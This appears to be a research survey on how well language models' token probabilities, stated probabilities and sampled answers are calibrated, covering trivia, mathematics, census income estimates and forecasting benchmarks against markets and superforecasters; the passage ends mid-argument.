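| Model and style of answer | Trivia and factual questions | Mathematics |
|---|---|---|
| Base, answering directly | Well calibrated | Well calibrated |
| Base, after a reasoning trace | Not tested | Underconfident |
| Post-trained, answering directly | Often overconfident | Often overconfident |
| Post-trained, after a reasoning trace | Not tested | Underconfident on GSM8K, overconfident on OpenMathInstruct-2 |

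Nearly all the base models were well calibrated when they answered directly, including those with fewer than a billion parameters. More accurate base models were no better calibrated than less accurate ones. A small model that knows little can still be calibrated if its answers vary widely from sample to sample. If its most common answer to a hard question appears in only 5 of 50 samples, its confidence is 0.1, and it is calibrated at that level if it gets a tenth of such questions right.

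Kadavath and colleagues found that calibration improved with size. Nakkiran and colleagues note the difference but do not explain it. One possible explanation is that small models lack the separate skill of matching an answer to its letter.

Reasoning traces made base models underconfident. Suppose a model reasons through a school mathematics problem 50 times. Thirty traces give the answer 18, and the other 20 contain various mistakes that lead to different answers. The model's confidence in 18 is 0.6, but an answer that so many separate traces agree on is almost always right. The same base models were calibrated on the same kinds of problem when they answered immediately, so the subject matter can't be the cause of the underconfidence. If a forecaster samples reasoning traces and counts the answers, the count may measure how often the reasoning goes wrong instead of how likely the most common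 answer is to be wrong.

Another comparison tested the base version of Mistral-7B, a version with supervised fine-tuning on instructions, and that fine-tuned version after direct preference optimization (DPO), which trains a model on pairs of preferred and rejected answers. When the models answered in sentences, the base and supervised versions were better calibrated than the DPO version, which was significantly miscalibrated.

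Supervised fine-tuning uses the same cross-entropy loss as pretraining, but DPO does not. The comparison therefore suggests that changing the objective harms calibration much more than learning to follow instructions does. It covers only one model of moderate size, but the result agrees with the earlier explanation of why training on rewards or preferences concentrates probability on a few answers.

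### Why learning to predict text might calibrate answers

When 70% of these base models' answers agreed, the models were right about 70% of the time, although nobody trained them to be. Nakkiran and colleagues explain this by showing that a simple change to a miscalibrated model would lower its pretraining loss.

Take all the questions on which a model's confidence is c, and let a be the share on which its most common answer is right. Now multiply the probability of every string that gives the most common answer by eᵗ, and rescale so that the probabilities of all strings sum to 1. A negative t makes the model less confident, and a positive t makes it more confident. The average loss on the correct answers changes by

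ΔL(t) = ln(1 − c + c eᵗ) − a t

At t = 0, the slope of this curve is c − a. The curve is convex (it bends upwards everywhere), so t = 0 is its lowest point exactly when c = a. If the model's confidence is 0.7 but it is right only 60% of the time, the best adjustment is t = −0.44. This lowers the confidence to 0.6 and reduces the average loss by 0.023 per question.

Their theorem covers all levels of confidence at once. A model can be adjusted by raising or lowering the probability of its most common answer by an amount that depends only on its confidence. The model is perfectly calibrated in this sense if and only if no such adjustment lowers its expected loss. Kalai and colleagues make a similar argument about thresholds on the probability of whole texts, but this one groups strings by meaning and compares them with the right answer.

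The theorem is proved, but it does not establish that real training reaches the point where no adjustment helps. Nakkiran and colleagues conjecture that it does, and their explanation relies on several further steps:

- Pretraining has to remove any improvement that is easy for the model to learn. Earlier work proves a weaker version of this claim. It is plausible because developers of language models watch the loss on unseen text closely and stop before it rises.
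- The adjustment has to be easy to learn. A language model writes one token at a time, so making "Lyon" less likely as the final answer means changing the probabilities of openings such as "The" and "He", depending on where each one leads. The researchers argue that this is easy if the model can predict the distribution of its own answers before it writes the first word. They prove that a small addition to the network could then make the adjustment, but not that training would find it.
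- The test questions have to resemble the training data. No developer pretrains a model only on trivia or school mathematics. Nakkiran and colleagues assume that pretraining text is varied enough for a model to behave as if it had been trained on each set of questions.

The second step explains why reasoning should cause trouble. A model that needs several lines of working to solve a problem can't predict its final answer at the start, so it can't adjust that answer's probability from the first token.

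To test this, the researchers trained small add-ons to five Qwen base models. Each add-on had to predict, from a GSM8K question alone, the distribution of answers the model would give, whether or not those answers were correct. Models whose add-ons did this well were also well calibrated. The add-ons did worst, and calibration was also poor, when the model used reasoning traces and when the smallest model answered in sentences. This supports the explanation, although the test covered only 15 combinations of model and answer style, all from one model family and one dataset.

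### Is overconfidence a category error?

Wagner and Abend argue that a model trying to answer correctly should give its best guess every time, so the probability that it produces an answer should be higher than the probability that the answer is right. Post-trained models' overconfidence is usually described as a calibration failure, which they call "a category error". They see the overconfidence that researchers keep finding as evidence for their account.

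Wagner and Abend criticize *Can Large Language Models Faithfully Express Their Intrinsic Uncertainty in Words?* (Yona and colleagues, 2024), among other papers. By their account, it treats the probability that a model generates an answer as the model's intrinsic confidence and compares this with how decisively the model words the answer. If a model hedges about an answer it would almost always give, the paper counts the hedging as unnecessary. The paper concludes that language models are poor at conveying their uncertainty faithfully.

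The disputed example is the question "When was Mark Bils born?" One model replies "March 22, 1958." Another gives the same date but adds that it isn't sure. If neither model has a better candidate, both should give that date every time. The date's sampling frequency would then be 100%, even if it had only a 30% chance of being right. Wagner and Abend think the second model is right to hedge, and that training it to express confidence equal to the sampling frequency would remove a useful warning.

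That criticism is convincing for models trained to maximize reward. It is weaker for base models answering directly, because Nakkiran and colleagues found that how often these models give an answer matches how often that answer is right. For these models, comparing an answer's wording with its frequency is a reasonable test.

Wagner and Abend use the same reasoning to object to the lower bound on a calibrated model's errors in *Calibrated Language Models Must Hallucinate* (Kalai and Vempala, 2024). Suppose a model's information gives one birthday a 40% chance and each of 30 others a 2% chance. The model will be right about 17% of the time if it samples dates with those probabilities, but 40% of the time if it always gives the most likely date.

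The example shows that calibrated sampling is a poor goal for a chatbot that answers questions, but it doesn't contradict the theorem. A model that always gives the most likely date is still wrong 60% of the time, and answering more consistently doesn't give it any more information about birthdays.

Some of the evidence fits Wagner and Abend's account less well than they suggest. They cite Kadavath and colleagues among papers that generally find language models poorly calibrated, but that paper mainly found that large base models are well calibrated. They also say that probabilities should be systematically higher than accuracy when a model answers questions, but post-trained models that reasoned about school mathematics were underconfident.

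Other errors would be faults whatever the output probabilities are meant to represent. Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense cite an experiment in which instruction-tuned models were significantly more confident in an answer when the conversation presented it as their own than when the same answer came from the user. The source of an answer does not change whether it is right, so if the models' confidence measured how likely the answer was to be right, it should have been the same both times.

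### Overconfident probabilities can still rank answers

Even if a chat model's probabilities are too high, they may still help find its mistakes. Plaut, Nguyen and Trinh (2024), in *Probabilities of Chat LLMs Are Miscalibrated but Still Predict Correctness*, found this for multiple-choice questions. Their result concerns how well the probabilities rank right answers above wrong ones, and that ranking can be good even when every probability is too high.

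The reward formula predicts this pattern, since it inflated the probabilities for the biased coins but kept them in the right order. If real training distorted all probabilities in the same way, rescaling could correct them. Rescaling with a single temperature worked in Kadavath and colleagues' experiment, which suggests that the distortion is sometimes roughly the same across probabilities.

The result by Plaut and colleagues is good evidence that these probabilities contain some information about correctness. It is compatible with Wagner and Abend's claim, which is only that a predictor's probabilities come with no guarantee beyond identifying its top answer, because probabilities can rank answers usefully without being guaranteed to. Such a ranking would help a company decide which of a chatbot's answers a person should check first, but the company still wouldn't know how many errors to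 expect among the rest.

Token probabilities can rank answers that sample counts leave tied. If a model gives its answers to two questions probabilities of 0.999 and 0.99999, each answer would usually appear in all 50 of 50 samples. Logprobs would rank the second above the first, but many commercial models don't provide them.

The wording of a question also affects a model's output probabilities. In *Mapping from Meaning*, Cox, Xu and colleagues (2025) argue that the spread of a model's answers to one wording may not reflect its uncertainty about the question itself. In one example, they take a question about who was British prime minister after Arthur Balfour and reword it as "Who succeeded Arthur Balfour as Prime Minister of Britain?"

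Cox and colleagues compared two ways of sampling six answers per question: asking six differently worded versions once each, or asking one version six times. On 1,000 questions each from TriviaQA and Natural Questions, varying the wording separated right answers from wrong ones better, without reducing accuracy. They call this an improvement in calibration, but their metric, AUC, measures ranking.

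This finding is also a reason to be cautious about good calibration results. A model could give a particular answer 90% of the time with one wording of a question and 50% with another, and still be calibrated on average over thousands of questions with either style of wording. A forecaster usually has one question, and would have to decide which of the two numbers to believe.

### What the writer of the answer knew

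Base models' good calibration is a puzzle for Wagner and Abend, who expect a prompt that asks a question, especially one with worked examples, to call for the single best answer. Each of Nakkiran and colleagues' prompts contained five examples, yet the base models spread probability across answers in proportion to each answer's chance of being right.

We can reconcile the two positions by considering what the writer of the answer knew. In Wagner and Abend's example of guessing a coin toss, the imagined writer knows the coin's bias but not how it landed, so the writer and the model have the same information. In a trivia quiz, the writer of the answer key knows the answer, but the model may lack that information. The model's probabilities then describe its uncertainty about what an informed person would write.

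Suppose a quiz asks where a group of novelists were born, and a model has learned enough to narrow each birthplace to two cities. The likelier city is correct for 70% of the novelists. To predict the answer key as well as possible, the model should give that city a probability of 0.7, which is also the city's chance of being right. Always naming the likelier city would get more quiz answers right than picking between the two cities at those probabilities, but giving it a probability of 1 would be a worse prediction of the key.

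Wagner and Abend describe this case, in which a writer has seen the outcome and reports it faithfully. They do not apply it to trivia, and instead treat factual questions as response prediction. The table shows, for four kinds of text, the token probability that minimizes expected loss when the information available to the model gives outcome A a 70% chance.

| Text that the model continues | What the writer knows | Best token probability for A |
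|---|---|---|
| The answer key to a quiz | The right answer | 0.7 |
| A news report written after a vote | The result | 0.7, if reporters mention both results equally readily |
| A one-word prediction by someone who always gives the likelier outcome | The same as the model | 1 |
| A one-word prediction by someone who matches probabilities | The same as the model | 0.7 |

The Mistral comparison fits this explanation. If the responses used in supervised fine-tuning mostly come from informed writers, learning to predict them should preserve calibration on factual questions. During preference training, the model no longer learns to predict what an informed writer would say.

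TruthfulQA, a set of questions about common misconceptions, provides another check. If many writers believe a falsehood, a model that predicts their answers will be confident and wrong. Nakkiran and colleagues did not test models on this set, but they expect different behavior there because it does not resemble the training data in the way their theory requires. Kadavath and colleagues found that large models were well calibrated on TruthfulQA when the prompt listed the options with letters. The two papers do not directly conflict, because the formats differ. A lettered list may lead a model to predict the correct answer on an exam, while an open question may lead it to predict what people repeat in conversation.

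The explanation is incomplete because a model may predict the imagined writer poorly even when that writer is informed. The writer of an exam key would choose "none of the above" whenever it was correct, but the models chose it too rarely even after seeing examples.

### From trivia to future events

People who write about a vote beforehand don't know the result, so their text contains guesses, hopes and stated odds. A base model that predicts this text well will reproduce those.

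Suppose the available information gives a housing bill a 35% chance of passing, and every columnist who has to answer yes or no writes "No". A model trained on those columns should give "No" a probability close to 1. Lowering that to 0.65, the bill's chance of failing, would raise the model's loss, because the loss compares its probabilities with what the columnists wrote, not with the outcome of the vote. Under Nakkiran and colleagues' theorem, the model would be perfectly calibrated as a predictor of what columnists write. So good calibration on trivia may not carry over to forecasts, even if all the theorem's conditions hold.

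However, a prompt that looks like a news report written after a vote, or like a quiz about last year's legislation, might produce a probability closer to the bill's chance of passing than a prompt that asks for a prediction. Pretraining text also includes reports written after votes, and a model often reaches the sentence that gives the result without having read enough to work it out. The best probability for "passed" at that point is the bill's chance of passing given the earlier text, apart from any bias in what people report.

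Such a prompt would still be subject to reporting bias, and events after the training data ended may not resemble earlier ones. A model calibrated on past votes could be wrong about a new legislature with a different majority.

Calibration on trivia does not automatically extend to other kinds of uncertainty. In experiments that stated the chances, base models kept favoring heads when a prompt described a coin that usually lands tails, and Lovering and colleagues found that models were uncalibrated even in simple stories about drawing marbles. Whoever writes such a story makes up which marble is drawn instead of reporting a fact, so the model has no informed writer to predict.

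Kadavath and colleagues provide more direct evidence on how well probability estimates carry over from one kind of question to another. They added an extra output to their largest model and trained it to predict, from the question alone, the chance that the model would answer correctly. Wagner and Abend's objection does not apply to this output because it is a separate estimator, not a token probability. The table compares a version trained on trivia alone with one trained on the first four tasks listed. Neither was trained on GSM8K.

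| Task | AUC, trained on trivia | Brier score, trained on trivia | AUC, trained on four tasks | Brier score, trained on four tasks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trivia | 0.864 | 0.151 | 0.873 | 0.145 |
| Arithmetic | 0.928 | 0.194 | 0.987 | 0.042 |
| Last word of a passage | 0.606 | 0.431 | 0.853 | 0.108 |
| Writing Python functions | 0.687 | 0.164 | 0.881 | 0.109 |
| School mathematics (GSM8K) | 0.624 | 0.200 | 0.752 | 0.121 |

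An estimator that always answered 0.5 would get a Brier score of 0.25. On questions asking for the last word of a passage, the estimator trained on trivia did much worse than that because it gave low probabilities to almost every question. On arithmetic, it ranked the questions very well by how likely the model was to get them right, but the probabilities themselves were inaccurate. Its Brier score was more than four times as high as after training that included arithmetic.

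Forecasting elections or legislation differs from trivia more than arithmetic does, because the training text doesn't contain the answer at all. If token probabilities behave like this estimator, they are more likely to rank future events usefully than to give each one the right probability.

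## How well do token and stated probabilities match real outcomes?

*Aligning LLMs with Human Uncertainty* (Dai, Teehan and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes quiz questions, which a model that knew enough could always answer with a confidence of 1, from forecasting, where some of the uncertainty comes from the event itself and more knowledge can't remove it. The right probability for such an event is often far from both 0 and 1, so a model that has only learned to name the most likely outcome should score badly. Researchers have tested this with census records, where a few facts about a person don't determine the answer, and with events that had not yet happened.

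### Estimating incomes from census records

*Evaluating language models as risk scores* (Cruz, Hardt and Mendler-Dünner, 2024) tested both token and stated probabilities on the same people. The study used 160,000 records from the 2018 American Community Survey, a large US census survey, and had 17 models estimate the chance that each person's income was above $50,000. Each prompt gave ten facts about one person, such as age, sex, race and place of birth. People who share all ten facts can have very different incomes, so even a perfect forecaster would often give a probability like 0.4.

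To get the token probability, the researchers listed "Below $50,000" and "Above $50,000" as options A and B and rescaled the probabilities of the two letters to sum to 1. Models often give one letter a higher probability regardless of which option it labels, so the researchers asked every question with the options in both orders and averaged the results. To get the stated probability, they asked the model how likely it was that the person earned more than $50,000. They started the answer with "0." and took the model's most likely digit at each of the next two steps.

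| Model | Calibration error, token | Calibration error, stated | Brier score, token | Brier score, stated | AUC, token | AUC, stated |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Post-trained** | | | | | | |
| GPT-4o mini | 0.24 | 0.05 | 0.24 | 0.16 | 0.85 | 0.83 |
| Mixtral 8x22B | 0.21 | 0.11 | 0.22 | 0.17 | 0.85 | 0.84 |
| Llama 3 70B | 0.27 | 0.25 | 0.27 | 0.23 | 0.86 | 0.84 |
| Mixtral 8x7B | 0.16 | 0.10 | 0.18 | 0.17 | 0.86 | 0.84 |
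| Yi 34B | 0.19 | 0.22 | 0.19 | 0.21 | 0.86 | 0.80 |
| Llama 3 8B | 0.32 | 0.23 | 0.30 | 0.23 | 0.85 | 0.81 |
| Mistral 7B | 0.21 | 0.16 | 0.22 | 0.19 | 0.83 | 0.83 |
| Gemma 7B | 0.61 | 0.33 | 0.59 | 0.30 | 0.84 | 0.78 |
| Gemma 2B | 0.63 | 0.28 | 0.63 | 0.31 | 0.73 | 0.50 |
| **Base** | | | | | | |
| Mixtral 8x22B | 0.17 | 0.13 | 0.19 | 0.18 | 0.85 | 0.82 |
| Llama 3 70B | 0.20 | 0.27 | 0.20 | 0.24 | 0.86 | 0.82 |
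| Mixtral 8x7B | 0.17 | 0.07 | 0.21 | 0.17 | 0.83 | 0.81 |
| Yi 34B | 0.25 | 0.15 | 0.22 | 0.19 | 0.85 | 0.83 |
| Llama 3 8B | 0.25 | 0.14 | 0.26 | 0.24 | 0.81 | 0.63 |
| Mistral 7B | 0.20 | 0.36 | 0.23 | 0.32 | 0.80 | 0.75 |
| Gemma 7B | 0.24 | 0.15 | 0.27 | 0.20 | 0.76 | 0.80 |
| Gemma 2B | 0.14 | 0.37 | 0.25 | 0.37 | 0.62 | 0.50 |

The post-trained Gemma models predicted that nearly everyone earned more than $50,000 and were right 37% of the time, so about 37% of the people must have earned that much. A forecaster who gave everyone a probability of 0.37 would get a Brier score of 0.233. Only about half of the models did better than that, whether they were scored on token probabilities or stated ones.

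The choice between token and stated probabilities made a large difference when GPT-4o mini predicted income. Its token probabilities ranked people well, with an AUC of 0.85, but their Brier score was slightly worse than the base rate's. Its stated probabilities had a calibration error of 0.05, compared with 0.24 for the token probabilities, though their AUC was slightly lower, at 0.83. Their Brier score of 0.16 beat the 0.18 of a simple statistical model (logistic regression) trained on 1.5 million records. A stronger statistical method trained on the same data had a Brier score of 0.13 and an AUC of 0.90.

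Stated probabilities were better calibrated than token probabilities on this task for every post-trained model except Yi 34B, one of the nine, whose results were unusual throughout the study. The improvement was not always useful. Gemma 2B's calibration error fell from 0.63 to 0.28, but its AUC fell to 0.50, so its stated probabilities were no better than chance at identifying who earned more.

Stated probabilities were better calibrated than token probabilities for five base models and worse for three others (Llama 3 70B, Mistral 7B and Gemma 2B). A base model is not trained to answer questions, so it may treat a request for a probability as text to continue.

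### Opposite errors in base and post-trained models

The token probabilities of base models were mostly too close to 0.5, and those of post-trained models were too close to 0 or 1. For example, both versions of Llama 3 70B had an AUC of 0.86, but the base version was underconfident by an average of 0.07 and the post-trained version was overconfident by 0.22. Post-training changed the probabilities without making them better at ranking people. The reward formula predicts this result for a model trained to give the best single answer.

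The overconfidence persisted when the prompt contained very little information. Cruz and colleagues first gave Mixtral 8x7B only each person's race and place of birth, then added more facts two at a time. The base and post-trained versions were both less confident when they had fewer facts, as they should be. But the post-trained version's scores were always much more spread out, with a standard deviation of 0.16 to 0.41, compared with 0.02 to 0.06 for the base version.

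Wagner and Abend's account explains this overconfidence, but not why the Gemma models put nearly everyone in the high-income group. A model that gives the most likely answer should predict "below $50,000" for most people. Gemma 7B's token probabilities still ranked people well, so they contained useful information, but the model's cutoff between high and low incomes was in the wrong place.

The base models' underconfidence is harder to explain. People who fill in a survey know their own income, so a model that predicts their answers should give each answer its true probability, just as it should when predicting the answer key to a quiz. One possible cause, which the study did not test, is a preference for one option letter. Suppose a model gives "above $50,000" a probability of 0.95 when it is option A and 0.35 when it is option B. The average is 0.65, but the same model without a letter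 preference would give 0.76. Averaging over the two orders stops the preference from favoring either answer, but it also pulls every probability towards 0.5.

### How far the census result extends

The researchers repeated the comparison on four other tasks, including whether a person had a job, had recently moved or had a long commute. On all five tasks, stated probabilities were better calibrated than token probabilities for most of the post-trained models, though their AUC was slightly lower on four. At least one model was very well calibrated on each task, but a different one each time. Someone who chose GPT-4o mini for its results on income would still have to test it before using it for another task.

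A model can also be well calibrated across a whole population but give inaccurate scores for groups within it. Two post-trained models, Mixtral 8x22B and Yi 34B, gave Black people scores that averaged 0.17 and 0.13 lower, respectively, than those for Asian people with the same actual chance of a high income. The other models had smaller gaps, and some base models erred in the opposite direction.

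The two prompts asked different questions, so the difference between token and stated probabilities may have more than one cause. *Same Answer, Different Confidence* (2026) reports that comparisons of token and stated confidence have reached conflicting conclusions, and that the measurement method can change which looks better, even for identical answers. But the census result held in eight of nine post-trained models, so the measurement method is unlikely to explain all of it.

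The models in the study are now old, and the only closed one, GPT-4o mini, dates from July 2024. Repeating the test on today's best closed models would be difficult because most of them no longer provide logprobs. The task is also easier than forecasting in one respect, because training text contains plenty of statistics about who earns what but cannot contain the result of next year's vote.

### Two studies of future events

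*Do Language Models Update their Forecasts with New Information?* (Yuan, Ding and Vlachos, 2025) tested both token and stated probabilities on questions about the future. The researchers paired questions from Metaculus, a website where people publish and update forecasts, with news reports, making 1,613 pairs. Six small models, with 1.5 to 8 billion parameters, answered each question with and without the news report. The researchers checked whether the report moved each model's probability in the same direction as the Metaculus crowd's forecast, and by a similar amount.

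The stated score, from 1 to 10, moved in the right direction (up, down or unchanged) in 22% to 35% of cases, depending on the model, compared with 21% to 34% for the number based on token probabilities. Stated scores did better for all six models, but always by less than one percentage point, and Yuan and colleagues reasonably conclude that neither method is clearly better. By either measure, the news moved every model's numbers further from the human reference on average.

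This is weak evidence about token probabilities as forecasts, because the researchers averaged the probabilities of all the tokens in the model's written answer. Suppose an answer has four routine tokens, each with a probability of 0.99, and the token "No", with a probability of 0.6. The average is 0.91, although the model gave "No" only 0.6 and was predicting that the event wouldn't happen. Twenty more routine tokens would raise the average to 0.97. The average therefore measures how predictable the wording was, whether the answer was "Yes" or "No", and a news report can change it just by changing how the model phrases its reply.

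The human reference is also flawed because a formula converts the crowd's probability before the comparison, turning 0.9 into 0.70 and 1 into 0.73. A model that exactly matched a confident crowd would therefore appear to be wrong. Yuan and colleagues chose not to score forecasts against outcomes because a reasonable forecast can score badly on a single question, but averaging a proper scoring rule over many questions avoids this problem.

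Yang and colleagues used the outcomes of 100 resolved events from Prophet Arena to compare the probabilities that five models stated with the share of "Yes" answers when each model answered ten times.

| Model | Brier score, stated | Brier score, share of "Yes" | Calibration error, stated | Calibration error, share of "Yes" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 0.165 | 0.239 | 0.020 | 0.071 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 0.166 | 0.231 | 0.036 | 0.110 |
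| Claude Sonnet 4 | 0.173 | 0.241 | 0.046 | 0.071 |
| Grok 4 | 0.186 | 0.238 | 0.117 | 0.115 |
| Llama 4 Scout | 0.196 | 0.267 | 0.153 | 0.129 |

Every model's stated probabilities had much better Brier scores than its sampling frequencies. Llama 4 Scout's sampling frequencies did worse than a constant forecast of 0.5, which scores 0.25, and the other models' did little better than it. But the sampling frequencies of Grok 4 and Llama 4 Scout were slightly better calibrated than their stated probabilities.

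Yang and colleagues point out that ten runs can only produce estimates in multiples of 0.1. If a model answers "Yes" with probability p, estimating p from ten runs adds p(1 − p)/10, or at most 0.025, to the expected Brier score. The gaps in the table range from 0.052 to 0.074, so this noise accounts for less than half of any of them. In another version of the test, the models gave a confidence score with each "Yes" or "No", and the researchers weighted the answers by those scores. GPT-5's Brier score improved from 0.239 to 0.181, which suggests that the "Yes" or "No" answers alone had left out information the model could express.

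Some of that information may have come from the market prices in the prompt. A model given a price of 35 cents for "Yes" can write 0.35. If it has to choose between "Yes" and "No", it can only convey the price by answering "Yes" at random 35% of the time, which models are bad at. The comparison is good evidence against estimating a probability by counting a chatbot's answers, but it may exaggerate how much better the model's own judgment is when it states a number.

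Neither study scored the token probability of "Yes" against the outcomes of future events, and few published tests have. Dai and colleagues write that current work on forecasting typically asks models to state probabilities, which are often overconfident. The case against using token probabilities to forecast events therefore rests mainly on theory, the census records and the results for sampling frequencies.

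### Number series, where token probabilities do make a forecast

Token probabilities have a better record when the text is a list of measurements. *Large Language Models Are Zero-Shot Time Series Forecasters* (Gruver, Finzi and colleagues, 2023) describes LLMTime, a method that writes the past values of a series as digits, separated so that each digit is one token, and has the model continue the list. Sampling many continuations gives a range of possible futures, and the digit probabilities give a complete forecast distribution.

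For example, take a list of daily high temperatures in degrees Celsius, each with two digits. Suppose the model gives the next first digit a probability of 0.15 for 2, 0.80 for 3 and 0.05 for 4. If the first digit is 3, the second is 5 or more with probability 0.4. The chance of a high of at least 35 degrees is then

0.80 × 0.4 + 0.05 = 0.37

A probability for the next day's weather is an event probability, and anyone can score it against what happens. For measurements with decimals, each string of digits represents a small range of values. Dividing the string's probability by the width of that range gives a probability density, which can be compared directly with ordinary statistical forecasts.

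Gruver and colleagues found that GPT-3 and Llama 2 matched or beat purpose-built forecasting models on a variety of time series, without being trained for the task. They also found that GPT-4 could do worse than GPT-3, which they attribute partly to how GPT-4 splits numbers into tokens and partly to poor calibration, probably caused by post-training.

The method avoids the main problems with reading probabilities from ordinary prose. Each value has only one spelling, and a weather station records every day's temperature, whether or not it is interesting. A list of measurements is therefore close to the complete and faithful reports that Wagner and Abend say are necessary for token probabilities to describe the world. It also resembles the lists of coin flips that worked better than a plain statement of the coin's bias.

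Two later papers extended the idea. In *LLM Processes* (2024), Requeima, Bronskill and colleagues add a text description to the numbers, so that the forecast can reflect information that isn't in the series. In *Chronos* (2024), Ansari, Stella and colleagues train models on time series instead of prose. Each token stands for a range of values, and its probability is by design the probability that the next value will fall in that range.

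These methods can forecast whether inflation will be above 3% in June, because inflation has a long numerical record, but they don't help with a one-time vote on a new housing bill, which has no earlier values to extrapolate from.

### Stories set in the future

In *ChatGPT Can Predict the Future when it Tells Stories Set in the Future About the Past*, Pham and Cunningham (2024) asked versions of GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 whose training data ended in September 2021 about events in 2022. Some prompts asked directly for a prediction. Others asked for fiction, either a story whose characters describe events that have already happened to them or a speech about the economy by Jerome Powell, then the chair of the US Federal Reserve. GPT-4 was considerably more accurate when asked for a story than when asked directly, especially about the winners of major Academy Awards.

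One possible reason is that the narrator of such a story already knows the result, so the model may draw on reports written after similar events rather than people's guesses. A simpler explanation is that chatbots are less reluctant to make predictions when writing fiction.

The share of stories in which an actor wins an award is still a poor estimate of the actor's chance of winning. Novelists choose outcomes that make a good story, and a post-trained model may choose the favorite nearly every time. A favorite with a 60% chance would then win in nearly every story, and if that actor won the real award, the share would look like an accurate forecast. Distinguishing such a favorite from a near-certain winner would take hundreds of events, and one year's awards provide only a few. OpenAI's later training could also have given the chatbots some information about 2022.

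### Comparisons with base rates and market prices

Brier scores from different benchmarks are not comparable, because some sets of questions are much harder than others. Each score needs a baseline from the same questions, and the least demanding one is to always forecast the base rate, the overall share of "Yes" outcomes. In *Can LLMs Predict the Future?*, Li, Li and Cong (2026) asked models for probabilities on questions from the prediction market Polymarket, without giving them news or prices. On about 1,500 questions that resolved after June 2025, the base rate scored about 0.216 (lower is better). Four Claude models scored between 0.183 and 0.192. The larger of two older Qwen models scored 0.210, which was not a significant improvement on the base rate, and the smaller one scored 0.234.

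The paper treats all of these questions as coming after the models' training data ended, but it lists a January 2026 cutoff for Claude Sonnet 4.6, so that model's training data could include some of the outcomes. Claude Opus 4.1 had the best score of the four models. Its training data ended in March 2025, too early to include any of the outcomes, so the modest advantage over the base rate seems to be real.

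Market prices are harder to beat. In Yang and colleagues' main evaluation, on events up to October 2025, GPT-5 had the best Brier score at 0.184, but the market prices scored 0.187, a difference well within the margin of error. GPT-5 was better calibrated than the market, with a calibration error of 0.042 against 0.069. But betting one dollar on whichever side was underpriced according to a model's forecast lost money for every model. Claude Opus 4.1 had the best average return, at 98 cents per dollar bet.

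The models had seen those prices, so matching them did not require much skill. Dominus (2026), writing under a pseudonym on a forecasting forum, made the same point about ForecastBench, which also supplies a price with its market questions. By 11 August 2026, the benchmark had tested 527 forecasters. Of those with enough resolved market questions, 442 had done worse than the price they were given, and none had beaten it after a correction for the number of tests. The benchmark's panel of expert humans had not beaten it either, so failing to beat the market does not show that a model is a poor forecaster by human standards.

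### Comparisons with skilled people

ForecastBench compares AI systems with superforecasters, people with an exceptional record in forecasting tournaments. In October 2025, *How well can large language models predict the future?* (Bastani, Kučinskas and Karger) reported that superforecasters were still ahead of every model. By July 2026, according to the Forecasting Research Institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench*, several systems were statistically indistinguishable from them. The best of these systems, from the company Cassi AI, also ranked above the superforecasters' median forecast on market questions.

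The human forecasts date from 2024, and the institute uses a statistical extrapolation to compare them with forecasts on newer questions. In *Not So Fast*, Good Judgment objects that those human forecasts are only a snapshot. Good Judgment sells superforecasters' forecasts, so it has an interest in the answer, but the institute also says that the extrapolation becomes less reliable over time. The institute planned to collect new human forecasts in autumn 2026.

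Metaculus runs tournaments in which people and AI systems forecast the same questions at about the same time, which avoids this problem. It compares a team of professional forecasters with a team of the ten best bots, programs that use language models to research questions and submit forecasts. The score for a yes-or-no question is

100 × ln(bot team's probability for what happened / professionals' probability for what happened)

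A score of −20 means that the bots gave the actual outcome a probability about 18% lower than the professionals did.

| Tournament | Bot team's average score against the professionals |
|---|---|
| Third quarter of 2024 | −11.3 |
| Fourth quarter of 2024 | −8.9 |
| First quarter of 2025 | −17.7 |
| Second quarter of 2025 | −20.0 |
| Spring 2026 | −1.25 |
| Summer 2026 | −0.26 |

*FutureEval Summer 2026 Results* (Wilson, 2026) reports that the last gap is far too small to be statistically significant, but that alone does not prove the teams are equally good. In the spring tournament, which had 99 shared questions, the 95% confidence interval for the gap ran from −4.9 to 2.4, so either team could have been somewhat better. Individual professionals also kept an advantage over individual bots in the summer, when four of the ten professionals beat every bot.

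Other results are similar. In *Tetlock Among the Machines*, de Neufville (2026) reported in August that bots held five of the top ten places in the Metaculus Cup, including first, with the contest still under way. He works with a company that builds such systems, and a year earlier he had written that models could not compete with the best people. In *The AI Forecasting Agenda*, Alexander (2026) wrote in November that specialized systems now equal or beat the best humans on traditional questions, and estimated that general-purpose models were about six months behind. The tournament results support rough equality between bots and the best humans more than a clear lead for either side.

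### Which kind of number the leading systems use

The forecasting systems whose methods are public use stated probabilities. Metaculus runs dozens of its own bots, which share one prompt but use different models. The prompt contains recent news and instructions to consider how each outcome could come about and to finish with "Probability: ZZ%". Each bot runs the prompt five times and combines the resulting probabilities. Cassi AI's system also uses several models, and another model produces the final forecast from their reasoning.

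These systems sample the model repeatedly, as Yang and colleagues did, but they combine the probabilities it writes instead of counting "Yes" answers. If five runs give 25%, 30%, 35%, 40% and 45%, the combined forecast is 35%. Counting the runs above 50% would give a forecast of 0%.

Metaculus also surveyed people who entered bots in its spring 2026 tournament and published answers from 48 of them. The listed strategies included combining several forecasts, estimating base rates, capping extreme probabilities and pushing forecasts further from 50%. None involved token probabilities. Some of the best systems are proprietary and their makers publish only an outline, so a few makers may use token probabilities without saying so.

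Reasoning may be part of the explanation. In the spring tournament, Metaculus ran eight models at standard and higher reasoning settings, and the higher setting scored better every time. GPT-5.1, for example, averaged 11.3 points at the higher setting and 4.6 at the standard one. Token probabilities are of little use after a reasoning trace and are often unavailable, so a bot maker who wants the accuracy that comes with reasoning has little choice but to ask for a stated probability.

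## What is gained and lost by asking the model to state a probability?

The public forecasting systems ask a model to write down a probability, and Wagner and Abend argue that this is also the right method in theory. Their argument is about what an ideal model would write, so it still needs to be tested on real models.

### The argument, premise by premise

Suppose again that the information available to a model gives a housing bill a 35% chance of passing. The argument runs as follows:

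1. A model trained to answer questions should give the response that scores best.
2. If the question is whether the bill will pass, the best response is "No". The model should write it every time, and nobody can recover the 35% from its token probabilities.
3. If the question is how likely the bill is to pass, the best response is the probability that the writer of the answer believes.
4. A model that answers this question well therefore writes the believed probability.
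5. If the belief is correct, the written number equals the event probability.

The third premise matters most. When the question asks for a probability, the best answer is itself a forecast, whereas aiming for the best answer to a yes-or-no question makes the output probabilities a poor forecast. The stated number also refers directly to the event, so nobody has to decide whether "probably passes" counts as "passes".

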